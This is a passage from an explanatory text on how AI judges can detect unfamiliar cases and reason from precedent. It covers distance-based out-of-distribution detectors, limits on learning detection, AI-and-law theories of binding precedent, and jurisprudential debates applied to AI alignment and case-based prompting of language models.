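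Suppose past cases have two uncorrelated features and centre on (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same Euclidean distance from the centre. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, because a value of 2 is ordinary for the first feature but four standard deviations from the mean for the second. When past cases fall into classes, such as refunds and denials, the builder usually computes one average per class and uses the new case's distance to the nearest average.

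The formula suits cases that form a bell-shaped cloud around each average. If the cases behind one average form two separate clusters, the average lies in the empty space between them, and a new case that falls there scores as perfectly familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports a statistical test showing that image embeddings did not have the assumed bell shape.

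The team then compared the two scores on the same image classifier, with k set to 50. The miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold lets 95 percent of familiar ones through, averaged 29 percent for the nearest-neighbour score and 38 percent for Mahalanobis. However, Mahalanobis did better on three of the five sets of unfamiliar images, so a builder who tested on only one kind could have picked either method. Mahalanobis missed 9 percent of photographed house numbers, against 28 percent for nearest neighbours, but 84 percent of pictures of places, against 48 percent.

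Scaling every embedding to length 1 can remedy part of this unevenness. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) connect the varying results of the Mahalanobis distance to large differences in embedding length. The scaling improved detection consistently across 44 image models.

### A version for cases close to the known ones

Unfamiliar cases that resemble known ones are harder to detect. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) explain why the plain Mahalanobis distance often misses them. It adds up differences over every dimension, but familiar and unfamiliar cases may look alike in most dimensions, and ordinary variation there masks the few in which they differ. Their relative Mahalanobis distance is the squared distance to the nearest class minus the squared distance to a single Gaussian distribution fitted to all past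 cases.

Suppose half of a desk's past cases are refunds, centred on (5, 0), and half are denials, centred on (−5, 0). Each group has a variance of 1 in both directions. Together, the cases centre on (0, 0), with a variance of 26 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

| New case | To the nearest class | To all past cases | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 9 | 10.0 | −1.0 |
| (2, 0) | 9 | 0.2 | 8.8 |
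| (5, 30) | 900 | 901.0 | −1.0 |

The case at (5, 3) is a typical refund with an unusual value in a feature that doesn't affect the verdict, while the one at (2, 0) falls between the classes. Of the two measures, only the relative distance separates them. But in the last row, a case thirty standard deviations from anything on record gets the same relative score as the typical refund, so a desk that adopts the relative distance should keep the plain one too.

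Ren and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. One test was to detect user requests that fit none of the intents a system knew. When the language model had no training on the task, the relative version raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92. When the model had been trained on the task, both versions reached 0.98.

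Training a model to classify better does not always help it detect unfamiliar cases, though. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) added a training term that pulls the images of each class into a tighter cluster. Classification accuracy rose, but the average AUROC for detection fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop is small and comes from one family of image tests, but it is a reason to retest the detector whenever the embedding model changes.

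### What a flag is worth

Suppose 1 percent of claims are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of familiar claims. Out of 10,000 claims, 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 80 of the 575 flagged claims, or about 14 percent, are unfamiliar, so a supervisor has to read, on average, about seven flagged claims to find an unfamiliar one.

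Raising the threshold has limited benefit. Even if the detector flagged only 1 percent of familiar claims and still caught 80 unfamiliar ones, only 45 percent of its flags would be right. In practice, the detector would also miss more unfamiliar claims at a higher threshold.

The same detector's flags are right much more often when unfamiliar cases are common. If the platform starts listing smart locks and 20 percent of claims become unfamiliar, 80 percent of flags are right. The share of claims flagged also rises, from 5.75 to 20 percent. That rise is better evidence that a new kind of claim has arrived than any single flag is, and the desk can see it without knowing which flags are right.

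Published tests often include a far larger share of unfamiliar cases than a desk would see. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar queries, which is a normal way to compare methods. With that mix, 94 percent of the flags raised by the detector in the example would be correct.

### Why case N passes

Case N, the guest shut out by a software update, differs from C in one factor. Suppose the threshold is a squared distance of 1, because most held-out claims at the refund desk differ from a stored claim in at most one factor. N then counts as familiar, and its nearest neighbour is a denial. No feature records that a third party changed the lock, so a better threshold would not fix this.

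If the desk adds that feature, N is at a squared distance of 2 from C and the detector flags it. The Mahalanobis distance increases even more. The feature never varied in the past, so its variance is zero and Σ has no inverse. Builders fix this by adding a small number to each variance. If they add 0.01, the new feature alone contributes 1/0.01 = 100 to N's score. The detector thus treats a new value as a warning in itself, but it would respond just as strongly to a guest who paid in a new currency. Someone also still has to think of the feature before the case arrives.

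Embedding the full text of the claim may not solve this problem, even though the guest would mention the update. A text's embedding is often the average of the embeddings of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so one strange sentence has little effect on the embedding of a long complaint.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging a text's token vectors can completely hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. In its toy example, every text has two tokens. Familiar texts have one near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages lie near (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two kinds.

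The AP-OOD method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a direction w and gives more weight to tokens that point along it. With w = (1, 1), the familiar text's tokens score 2 and −2, so nearly all the weight goes to the first and the weighted average is about 1.9. The unfamiliar text's tokens both score 0, so their weighted average is also 0, and the texts are now easy to separate.

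The team tested this on a model trained to summarise BBC news articles, using other kinds of text as the unfamiliar inputs. The table gives miss rates in percent, based on the embeddings of the input text.

| Unfamiliar text | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 92 | 99 | 13 |
| Newsroom (other news) | 64 | 88 | 6 |
| Reddit posts | 2 | 51 | 0 |
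| Samsum (chat dialogues) | 0.2 | 3 | 0 |

The standard detectors recognised chat dialogues as unfamiliar but failed to flag almost all the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Inputs that differ only slightly from the training data can still cause errors. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a summariser trained on BBC articles often produced an image copyright notice when given CNN articles. AP-OOD does not solve the problem everywhere, since on English–French translation it lowered the miss rate only from 77 to 70 percent.

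### Detection as a gate for retrieval

An AI judge that looks up precedents resembles a retrieval-augmented system, in which a language model answers from documents that a search has found. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues add a detector that decides, before such a system answers, whether the stored documents can support an answer. The detector reduces the embeddings to a few directions, such as those along which the documents vary most, and looks for known queries within a fixed radius of the new one. If it finds none, it treats the query as out of domain. Otherwise it gives the query the majority label of the known queries it found.

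Across 16 domains, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that such light detectors were competitive with language models prompted to make the same decision, and were faster and cheaper. But most of the out-of-domain queries came from other subject areas, which makes them much easier to spot than N. The builders also tuned the radius on examples of out-of-domain queries, and a desk that has not yet received a smart-lock claim would have no such examples.

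One test used hostile questions that 4chan users had sent to a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines. The stored answers turned out to cover some of them. The team therefore separates whether a system can answer a question from whether it is allowed to, and uses a different filter to decide what is allowed. In another experiment, with 150 queries of each kind, out-of-domain queries mainly made the responses less relevant. The corresponding failure for an AI judge would be a fluent verdict based on precedents that have little to do with the case.

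### Far away or likely to be wrong

A case can be far from the past ones and still be easy. If a worn lock jams on a houseboat, there may be no similar claim on file, but the guest plainly deserves a refund. Case N is hard even though it is close to C. The desk wants to know which verdicts are likely to be wrong, but a detector measures distance.

Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, measured how closely the two are related. Their models judge whether C or C++ code contains a security flaw. The data pair each flawed function with its repaired version, which often differs by only a few tokens, so many near-identical cases have opposite verdicts. The test set contains familiar code as well as new patterns of repair, projects left out of training, and flaws disclosed in 2024.

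The team sorted the test functions into ten equal bins by distance from the training data. A fine-tuned CodeBERT model judged 83 percent of functions correctly in the nearest bin and 48 percent in the furthest, where guessing would get 50. Distance was much worse at identifying individual mistakes than at predicting this drop in accuracy. The probability that a randomly chosen misjudged function was further from the training data than a correctly judged one was only 0.593. Even in the three nearest bins, 28 percent of verdicts were wrong.

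Distance also ranked the kinds of shift in the wrong order of difficulty. The code from 2024 was furthest away, at an average of 0.71, against about 0.65 for the unseen projects. Yet the model judged 57 percent of the 2024 code correctly and only 52 percent of the code from unseen projects. Ievtushenko and colleagues trace this to direction, meaning that it matters which past cases a new one is near as well as how near it is. The conventions of an unseen project moved repaired functions towards flawed training examples, which caused false alarms. Among all repaired functions, the false alarm rate was 9 percent in the tenth with the least pull towards flawed neighbours and 59 percent in the tenth with the most.

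Some kinds of case are hard even when they are familiar. Two types of memory error lay at nearly the same average distance, 0.55 and 0.57, but the model judged 72 percent of one correctly and 54 percent of the other, even though it had 1,636 training examples of the harder type. The paired functions were harder still. The model got both members right in 40 percent of familiar pairs and in 19 to 23 percent of pairs under the three shifts. Random guessing would get both right in 25 percent of pairs.

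Distance still adds information beyond a model's own confidence. When the team used CodeBERT's distances to sort verdicts from a separate language model, Qwen2.5-Coder, into bins, Qwen's accuracy fell from 68 to 54 percent across the bins, but its average confidence only from about 0.81 to 0.78. A desk could use distance to decide which verdicts to check first, but a short distance doesn't guarantee that a verdict is correct. A later section covers other methods that can provide guarantees about the error rate among accepted verdicts.

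The study also shows that detection scores can be much lower on harder tests. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues, 2025) reported an AUROC of 0.999 for telling pictures of animals and vehicles from pictures of house numbers. On the study's code, the best nearest-neighbour detector averaged 0.739 over the three shifts, and a simplified Mahalanobis distance scored 0.547. The best k was 1, probably because code forms many small clusters and a single match is enough to make a function familiar.

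### When detection cannot be learned

Better embeddings will not remove every failure. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves limits that hold for any algorithm trained only on familiar cases. Under its definition, detection is learnable for a family of situations if some algorithm approaches the best available detector as the number of past cases grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the family.

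Under mild conditions, detection is not learnable when familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap. Suppose half of the refund desk's familiar claims are flood claims with the factors p1, p3 and d2, and half of its unfamiliar claims are software lockouts with the same three factors. All other claims are easy to sort. If α is the share of unfamiliar claims, passing every claim with those factors gives an error of α/2, and flagging them all gives (1 − α)/2. The best detector passes them when α is below one half and flags them when it is above. But the training cases are all familiar, so they contain no information about α. Whatever the algorithm does will therefore be worse than the best detector for some values of α, however many past cases it trains on.

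Fang and colleagues showed that even when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap, detection can be unlearnable if the detectors under consideration have limited complexity. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removed that restriction and also allowed the number of cases needed to differ from one situation to the next, but detection still failed. Any finite set of past cases leaves gaps, and without further assumptions nobody can tell whether a gap belongs to familiar cases not yet seen or to unfamiliar ones.

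Several assumptions make detection learnable again:

- The number of possible descriptions is finite, familiar and unfamiliar cases never share one, and the detector is flexible enough.
- There are finitely many possible distributions of familiar cases, and for each of them one rule is close to the best on familiar cases and on every kind of unfamiliar case that might accompany them.
- A minimum gap separates familiar from unfamiliar cases. Fang and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour detection then works if all cases lie in a bounded region.
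- Familiar and unfamiliar cases do not overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly from place to place.

Garov and Chaudhuri add that, with a minimum gap or a smooth density, the same number of past cases is enough for every situation if the familiar cases also lie within a region of known size. Otherwise the number needed depends on the situation, and a builder cannot know it in advance.

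The refund desk has trouble meeting these conditions. Its factors allow only finitely many descriptions, but they give N and a flood claim the same one. Using each claim's full text would distinguish the two, but then the possible descriptions would be practically unlimited and nothing would ensure a gap between them. Fang and colleagues conclude that near cases may not be learnable and that no single detector will work everywhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) prove further impossibility results in a version of the theory adapted to the measures researchers usually report.

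These theorems concern the worst situation in a family of situations, so they do not show that a particular detector will fail on a particular desk's cases. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that detectors succeed on benchmarks because the data there have convenient properties. A builder should therefore check whether the desk's own cases share those properties.

### Checking a verdict against its nearest cases

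A flag tells a supervisor that a case is unusual but not in what way. In 2020, Lau and Biedermann, in *Assessing AI Output in Legal Decision-Making with Nearest Neighbors*, proposed that courts ask for the nearest training examples themselves. They point out that no one would accept an appeal court that reviewed a ruling by looking up how often the lower court had been reversed. A system's overall error rate is just as incomplete a reason for trusting one of its outputs. When the system sorts cases into categories, their check has three clear outcomes:

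- If the nearest example is similar and its category matches the output, the check raises no doubt.
- If it is similar but its category differs, the case is borderline or the system draws the line badly.
- If it is not similar, the case is one of "first impression" for the system, and the court should be sceptical of the output.

Lau and Biedermann apply this to scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If the training data contain nobody similar, they say, the court may have reason to disregard the score. That use is sound, but comparing the score with the nearest neighbour's outcome is less informative here. If 30 percent of a group reoffend, a correct low-risk score will disagree with the nearest neighbour's record about 30 percent of the time. They also suggest looking at more neighbours, which gives a better estimate.

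The check also uses the system's measure of distance, which may not match a person's. Lau and Biedermann give the example of an actor's photograph altered to add patterned glasses. People still recognize him, but some face-recognition systems do not.

If applied mechanically, the check would approve denying N, because the nearest case, C, is close and was also a denial. But a supervisor who reads C will see that the power failed while the guest was inside, so that guest had somewhere to sleep. This was one of five factors in the distance, but the supervisor can ask whether the reason for denying C still holds for a guest locked out in the street.

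## What past decisions settle and where they are silent

A distance measure cannot check whether the reason for denying C still holds, as the supervisor does. It counts every difference between two cases as a reason to decide them differently. But if the desk has refunded one guest and the next guest has an even better claim, the difference is a reason to refund again. Researchers in AI and law have built theories of precedent on this point. An AI judge can use such a theory to work out which verdicts its past cases require and which they leave open.

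### Arguing from factors

Between 1985 and 1990 Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed HYPO, a program that argued about the misuse of trade secrets. Prakken (2025) explains in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications* that legal classification often has no clear rules, only tentative reasons for and against a conclusion, which courts weigh case by case. HYPO therefore stored each case as the factors favouring the plaintiff, the factors favouring the defendant, and the decision. For example, it helps the plaintiff to have taken security measures, and it helps the defendant if anyone could reverse-engineer the product.

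A HYPO argument has three turns. For case N, the guest locked out by a software update, it would go like this:

1. The guest cites A, a refund that shares p1 (could not enter) and p3 (reported promptly) with N.
2. The host distinguishes A, which means pointing to differences that weaken it as a precedent. A had p2 (a defect in the host's control), which N lacks, and N has d2 (a cause outside the host's control), which A lacked. The host also cites C, a denial that shares d2.
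3. The guest distinguishes C, because that guest was already inside.

The host cannot cite B, because B and N have no denial factor in common.

CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed between 1991 and 1997, added a hierarchy of factors. In it, a nondisclosure agreement and security measures both support a broader factor, that the owner tried to keep the information secret. If the precedent had an agreement and the new case has only security measures, the new owner can play down the difference because both owners tried to protect the information. A refund desk could likewise add a factor for "the host chose equipment that an outside company controls" and group it with p2 under "the host was answerable for access". The guest in N could then argue that choosing a smart lock makes up for the missing p2, but only because whoever drew up the hierarchy had already decided that the two factors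 belong together.

### When a past case binds

HYPO and CATO produce arguments for both sides but do not determine who must win. The philosopher John Horty has developed a theory since 2011 that does so for some cases. It rests on a fortiori reasoning, from the Latin for "with stronger reason". A past case won by one side binds a new case if the new case has

- at least the factors that favoured the winner, and
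- no factors for the loser beyond those in the past case.

In symbols, let G be the past case and F the new one, with a plus sign for the factors that favour G's winner and a minus sign for the rest. Then G binds F if G⁺ ⊆ F⁺ and F⁻ ⊆ G⁻. None of the desk's three cases binds N:

| Past case | Decision | Claims that it binds | Why it does not bind N |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refunded | p1, p2 and p3, with no denial factor | N lacks p2 and adds d2 |
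| B | Denied | d1, with no refund factor except p1 | N lacks d1 and adds p3 |
| C | Denied | d2, with no refund factor except p3 | N adds p1 |

N is therefore open, and the desk can decide it either way without contradicting itself. Most possible claims are also open. Five factors allow 32 combinations, of which A settles one and B and C together settle seven, leaving 24 open.

In an additional case, D, a burst water main blocked the entrance, the guest reported it two days late, and the desk gave a refund. D has p1 and d2. N also has p1, its only denial factor is d2, and its prompt reporting can only help the guest. D therefore binds N, and the desk must give a refund. D also settles six other open combinations, so the number of settled combinations rises from 8 to 15.

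With equal weights, N is as far from C as from D, so a search for the nearest case would end in a tie. The a fortiori rule breaks the tie because it uses the direction of each difference. N differs from C by p1 and from D by p3, and both differences favour the guest.

The rule also works with numbers. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a 30-year-old with five earlier offences who was rated at high risk of reoffending. If youth and earlier offences both raise the risk, a 24-year-old with ten offences must get the same rating, and so must an 18-year-old with sixty, even if nobody similar is on file. A distance detector would flag the 18-year-old as unfamiliar, although the precedent settles the rating. N, by contrast, is close to C but still open.

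However, no finite set of cases can settle every combination of age and offences. For example, a person might be a year older than the oldest person rated high-risk and have one more offence than anyone rated low-risk. No high rating binds in this case because the person is too old, and no low rating binds because they have too many offences.

All of this depends on the list of factors. If the desk decides that a guest's right to claim against the lock's maker favours denial, and N's guest has that right but D's did not, D no longer binds N. Rigoni (2021), in *AA-RM Wrestling*, warns that people often encode cases by hand, so the modeller could rig the result.

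### Why the recorded reason matters

The version of the theory described so far is the result model, in which each decision shows only that all the winner's factors together outweighed all the loser's. Horty's reason model also uses the judge's stated reason, which is the subset of the winner's factors that the judge thought sufficient.

Suppose a storm cut the power to an electronic lock and the host had forgotten to charge its backup battery. This claim has p1, p2 and d2, and the staff refunded it. Under the result model, the decision does not bind N, because N lacks p2. Under the reason model, whether it binds N depends on the reason the staff wrote down. If their reason was only that the guest could not enter, they ranked p1 above d2, and N must also end in a refund. If their reason was both the lockout and the neglected battery, N stays open. An AI judge that stores only facts and outcomes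 cannot tell these two situations apart.

Later courts can sometimes override the rule from a past decision. Rigoni gives the example of a court that enforces an oral agreement to deliver fifty widgets, on the rule that an oral agreement favours the plaintiff. Later courts may decline to enforce an oral agreement when a case has a new set of opposing reasons, but they may not reverse a weighing that an earlier court has already made.

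As a result, staff can lose freedom in later cases by following a rule they could have distinguished. Suppose they refunded A because the guest could not enter. Nothing in A favoured denial, so the decision did not rank p1 above any other factor. When D arrived, the staff could have distinguished it from A because d2 was new, but they followed A's rule. They may have thought they were changing nothing, but this decision ranked p1 above d2, so they could no longer deny N. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, credit this finding to Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon, and add that following a rule can tighten the constraint on later cases but cannot switch a case already bound to one outcome to the other.

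The order in which cases arrive can therefore change their outcomes. If N had come first and the desk had denied it, that denial would have bound D, which has the same denial factor and a weaker claim. The guest at the flooded entrance would have got nothing, even with the same facts in both claims and the same first three decisions by the desk. An AI judge that settles thousands of open cases a day makes many such choices, and each time the open case it happens to decide first becomes the precedent.

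### How real records behave

The theory assumes that past decisions are consistent with one another. Van Woerkom and colleagues tested this by treating every record in several data sets as a precedent. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to find which outcome each feature favours. They counted a record as consistent if no other record required the opposite outcome.

| Records | Number | Consistent | Source of the outcomes |
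|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants | 5,873 | 8% | Whether each person reoffended |
| COMPAS, relabelled | 907 | 100% | A short rule about age and earlier offences |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 99% | A formal statement of the law |
| Welfare benefit | 99,988 | 49% | Invented eligibility rules |
| Welfare benefit, fewer features | 96,348 | 100% | The same rules, simplified |
| Phone company customers | 7,010 | 96% | Whether each fictional customer left |

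Two people account for much of the conflict in the COMPAS records. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend. By the a fortiori rule, none of the 4,036 people with lower-risk profiles should have reoffended either, but 1,765 did. The other was a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did reoffend. By the same rule, nearly 5,000 people with higher-risk profiles should also have reoffended, but 2,296 did not. Other methods can outvote an odd record or average it out, but under this rule a single record binds every stronger case. If an employee refunded D by mistake, the rule would require the same mistake in N.

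Van Woerkom and colleagues point out that reoffending is not a decision, so one woman's new offence sets no precedent for what other people will do. A rating of her risk, however, should constrain later ratings. When they replaced the outcomes with those of a simple risk rule, the conflicts disappeared. This test fairly demonstrates the difference, but human decisions are probably less predictable than a simple rule and more predictable than reoffending.

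The inconsistencies in the welfare records had another cause. The invented benefit paid for visits to a spouse in hospital. A short distance to the hospital helped the claim if the spouse was an in-patient and hurt it if the spouse was an out-patient, but the theory requires each feature to always favour the same side. Van Woerkom and colleagues quote an older example of the same problem: rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be a reason to go. Once they removed distance, type of patient and sex, and simplified the rules to match, every record was consistent.

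A high consistency score can also mean that the records hardly constrain one another. Of the phone company's 7,010 customer records, 6,009 had an outcome that no other record required. A different way of working out which outcome each feature favours reduced that number to 1,259, but it also reduced consistency from 96 to 59 percent. A builder should check how many cases the past decisions settle as well as how often they conflict.

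Prakken describes one way to handle noise, a measure that Joeri Peters and colleagues call authoritativeness. A precedent's authoritativeness is the share of cases at least as strong for the same side that were decided for that side. The 49-year-old woman's record scores about 54 percent and the young man's about 56 percent, so neither deserves much weight. Other conflicts reflect a change in the law or a disagreement between courts. For these, *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) proposes using the dates of the decisions and the rank of the courts to choose between precedents.

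A trial at the Dutch driving licence office gives an idea of how much precedent settles in practice. The office did not want machine learning, because it could not explain the results. Joep Nouwens, a master's student, used 15,843 decisions on whether people were fit to drive, described by 123 features, and set aside a fifth for testing. Copying the decision in the nearest case gave the right answer 92 percent of the time. The a fortiori rule needed a fallback for cases where precedent allowed both answers or required both. The rule was right 70 percent of the time with "fit" as the fallback, 64 percent with "unfit", and 91 percent with the nearest case's decision.

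We can also estimate from these figures, which Prakken reports, how often the rule gave no usable answer. For each undecided case, exactly one of the "fit" and "unfit" fallbacks is right, so the sum of their accuracies, 70 + 64 = 134, must equal the undecided percentage plus twice the percentage that precedent settled correctly. Together with the 91 percent, this means that precedent left between 48 and 66 percent of the test cases to be decided by the nearest cases. Precedent added no accuracy, though it may still make the cases it settled easier to explain. Prakken also cautions that accurate prediction is evidence of legal correctness only if the system and the people apply the same knowledge and reason with it in the same way.

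### Cases without listed factors, and cases with norms

These methods require somebody to read every past case and list its factors, and a new kind of case may require a new factor. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) lists factors only for the new case. A language model then reads each past case as plain text and judges whether the new case's factors cover everything in it. If they do, the model identifies which of them the past case contains. If the refund desk added a factor for software updates, staff would not have to reread the old files.

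The last step is a formal argument that starts from a default verdict. A past case is relevant only if the new case has all its factors. A relevant case with the opposite outcome overturns the default, unless a more detailed relevant case overturns that case. Unlike Horty's theory, this method ignores which side each factor favours. For N, only C is relevant, so the method denies the refund whatever the default is. If D is on file too, both cases are relevant and neither is more detailed, so the verdict is always the opposite of the default. The a fortiori rule requires a refund in N if D is on file and leaves N open otherwise.

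Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested the method on invented credit card applications described by up to ten factors. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the result the formal argument would give if the factors were listed perfectly. With OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and rejection as the default, accuracy was 24 percent when the new application had six factors and 98 percent when it had all ten.

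The high score is easy to reach because an application with all ten factors covers every past case, so the model only has to keep answering yes. With six factors, only about one past case in 16 is relevant, and the models tended to call irrelevant cases relevant. They were weak at noticing when a past case contains a factor that the new one lacks, which an AI judge needs to do when it faces an unfamiliar case.

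*Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning* (Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori, 2026) adds norms, meaning obligations and permissions. Each past case carries the rules that led from its facts to its outcome, such as "if the contract is not void, the defendant must pay the plaintiff". Similarity then depends on shared legal consequences as well as shared facts, and two cases with no consequence in common do not count as similar. If the desk's rules require a host to give every guest a way in, A and N both involve a breach of that duty, while C does not. When equally similar cases support opposite outcomes, the system follows the one with higher priority, such as one from a higher court. If neither has priority, it gives no answer.

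Besides a win for either side, their system can return a question mark. This can mean that the rules positively permit either decision or that the information supports neither. The desk should treat these situations differently. A phone call may settle the matter if N's file does not record whether the host knew about the update, but more facts will not help if the file is complete and the desk has never ranked a lockout against an outside cause.

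### Whether an open case has a right answer

Legal philosophers disagree about what a judge does when existing law does not settle a case. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares three of them. H.L.A. Hart held that general words have a core of clear meaning and a vague fringe. A worn lock is plainly a "defect", but a lock that works exactly as its maker's update intended may not be. Because lawmakers cannot foresee every case and their aims are not fully settled, judges at the fringe make "a fresh choice between open alternatives", balancing the interests involved. On this view, the desk has no correct verdict on N to discover and should use its discretion openly.

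Ronald Dworkin thought judges remain bound by principles when the rules are unclear. A judge first lists possible interpretations of the past decisions and discards those that fit them badly or express no principle of justice. From the rest, the judge chooses the one that gives the whole body of law its best moral justification. The desk's two candidate rules both fit A, B and C. The lockout rule rests on the principle that nobody should pay for a room they could not use, and the host-control rule rests on the principle that nobody should bear a cost they could not prevent. Dworkin's judge has to decide which principle better justifies the desk's practice as a whole.

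This gives each judge an answer to look for, but two judges may still find different answers. Caputo notes that Dworkin conceded this. When justice and fairness conflict, judges rely on their own working sense of the law, which can be more instinct than analysis.

Cass Sunstein would have the desk avoid such large questions. He says lawyers reason by analogy, using principles only slightly more general than the cases themselves. The staff might all agree that a guest left in the street should get a refund, even though one cares about the contract, another about safety and a third about the platform's reputation. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement and thinks it helps people with different values live under the same law.

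Analogy needs a standard of relevance that it cannot supply itself, which is the same objection Watanabe and Goodman raised about similarity. Sunstein replies that general theories are too inflexible to supply that standard well either. He argues that considered judgments about particular cases should come first, and that principles should grow out of the effort to make those judgments cohere. He later accepted that some theory is necessary.

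Critics also object that in a hard case a judge can pick whichever analogy gives the desired result. Sunstein thinks that broad principles make this worse. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed forced sterilisation. Justice Holmes used analogies there, but Sunstein reads the decision as resting mainly on a very general appeal to public welfare, which Holmes never tested against narrower principles. Although the example shows how a broad principle can mislead, it doesn't show how to choose between A and C when both analogies are careful.

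Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between discretion and right answers. In an essay on AI alignment, he argues that there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept to new cases, but people can still care a great deal about how it is extended. One of his examples is whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. Several ways of extending our moral practices may fit every judgment we have made so far, but we want the one we would reach by our own way of reflecting, even though we can't describe that way very well. An AI system could therefore extend a concept consistently but in a way that the people affected would reject. Different people may also reflect differently, so the system's builder has to decide whose way of reflecting it should follow.

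Carlsmith also argues that the stakes are limited, because many edge cases matter less due to the same features that make them edge cases, people get such questions wrong all the time without disaster, and an AI system that is unsure can often ask. This applies only partly to N. The desk can ask a supervisor, but a night in the street is just as bad for the guest when its cause is new.

### Applying the debate to AI

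Caputo uses this debate to criticise two ways of aligning AI systems with human values. The first is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to prefer outputs that fit a list of written principles. This resembles Dworkin's approach. The second is the use of case repositories by Feng and colleagues, with whom Caputo now works, and it is closer to Sunstein's.

Principles are vague. A model told to do what is good for humanity will interpret that phrase through patterns in its training data, and nobody can predict how it will apply the phrase to a new case. Caputo accepts that Dworkin's theory has the same weakness. The proposed remedy is to attach to each principle a varied set of cases that people have decided under it. Caputo suggests resolving conflicts between principles with higher-order principles, for instance that majority opinion normally prevails but gives way when basic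 rights are at stake.

Caputo objects that experts choose which facts to vary in case repositories, so the cases reflect what a small group already thinks is important. Caputo would replace the experts with a language model that generates varied cases from principles the public has chosen, and let people discuss the results. But this only moves the choice of facts from the experts to the language model, and the reasons for the model's choices would be harder to inspect.

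The two methods can also be combined. Anthropic has asked about a thousand people to propose and vote on principles for a model. Caputo would also show such participants concrete cases and look for ones where people who chose different principles agree on the outcome. Caputo says only experiments can show whether this improves alignment. If supporters of the lockout rule and supporters of the host-control rule agreed on N, the refund desk would have a good reason to record the verdict as a precedent. If the two groups split, the desk would know what they disagree about, but someone with authority would still have to choose.

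## Giving a language model past cases to decide from

A language model can compare a new case with past ones without a list of factors. The builder puts a few past decisions into the model's input, usually next to the written rules, and asks for a verdict. This is easy to set up, but it doesn't determine how the model uses the past cases. Researchers have observed models following the recorded decisions, reacting to the facts, and ignoring both to rely on what they learned in training.

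### Case Law Grounding

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, proposed a procedure with three steps:

1. A search retrieves the 15 past cases whose embeddings lie closest to that of the new case.
2. For each retrieved case, the language model receives the new case, the old case and the old decision, and answers whether the old case is relevant. It handles each pair separately.
3. The verdict is the most common decision among the cases that the model marked as relevant. If two decisions tie, the one with the nearest case wins.

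The model never gives a verdict itself. It only picks the precedents, and a count does the rest.

Suppose the refund desk runs this procedure on case N, the guest locked out by a software update, with only A, B and C on file. If the model marks A alone, the guest gets a refund. If it marks A and C, refund and denial get one vote each, and the desk denies the refund because C is nearer to N. If it marks nothing, the procedure treats all the retrieved cases as tied, so the desk again follows C, the nearest, and denies the refund. This last rule suits unfamiliar cases badly, because a person should probably look at a case when no precedent applies, but the procedure copies the nearest decision.

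Chen and Zhang tested the procedure on two tasks. One was to predict whether moderators had kept or removed comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5 as each of two groups of people would. Both groups had seen toxic posts online, but only one had been a target of them. For comparison, the same model decided from written guidelines. People also made decisions with cases and with guidelines. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with cases than with guidelines.

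| Group | Language model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Games (Reddit) | 32.9 | 16.0 |
| Coronavirus (Reddit) | 23.9 | 23.3 |
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| AmItheAsshole (Reddit) | 10.6 (not significant) | 3.3 (not significant) |

In AmItheAsshole, people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Chen and Zhang suspect that cases helped less there because the moderators tend to be lenient even with doubtful posts.

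These gains are large, but the test favored the method because the precedents and the test cases came from a random split of the same records, so few test cases can have been of a new kind. Past decisions also show how moderators enforce their guidelines, which may not be clear from the guidelines themselves. The samples were also small. In the human version, the Coronavirus result comes from a single batch of ten comments. The language model was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

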